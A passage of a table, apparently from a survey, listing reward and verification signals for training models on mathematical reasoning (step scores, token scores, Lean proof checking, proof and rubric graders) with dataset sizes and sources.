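| Step scores, automatic labels | MATH problems with answers | Over 300,000 partial solutions, with 20 completions each | Setlur and colleagues |
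| Token scores from PRIME | 150,000 problems with answers | Same answers | Li, Zou and Liu |
| Proof check in Lean | About 80 million formal statements | None | Hubert and colleagues |
| Proof grader | 17,503 proof problems | Expert grades for a sample of proofs | *DeepSeekMath-V2* |
| Rubric grader | About 5,000 proof problems | One AI-written rubric per problem | Qu and colleagues |
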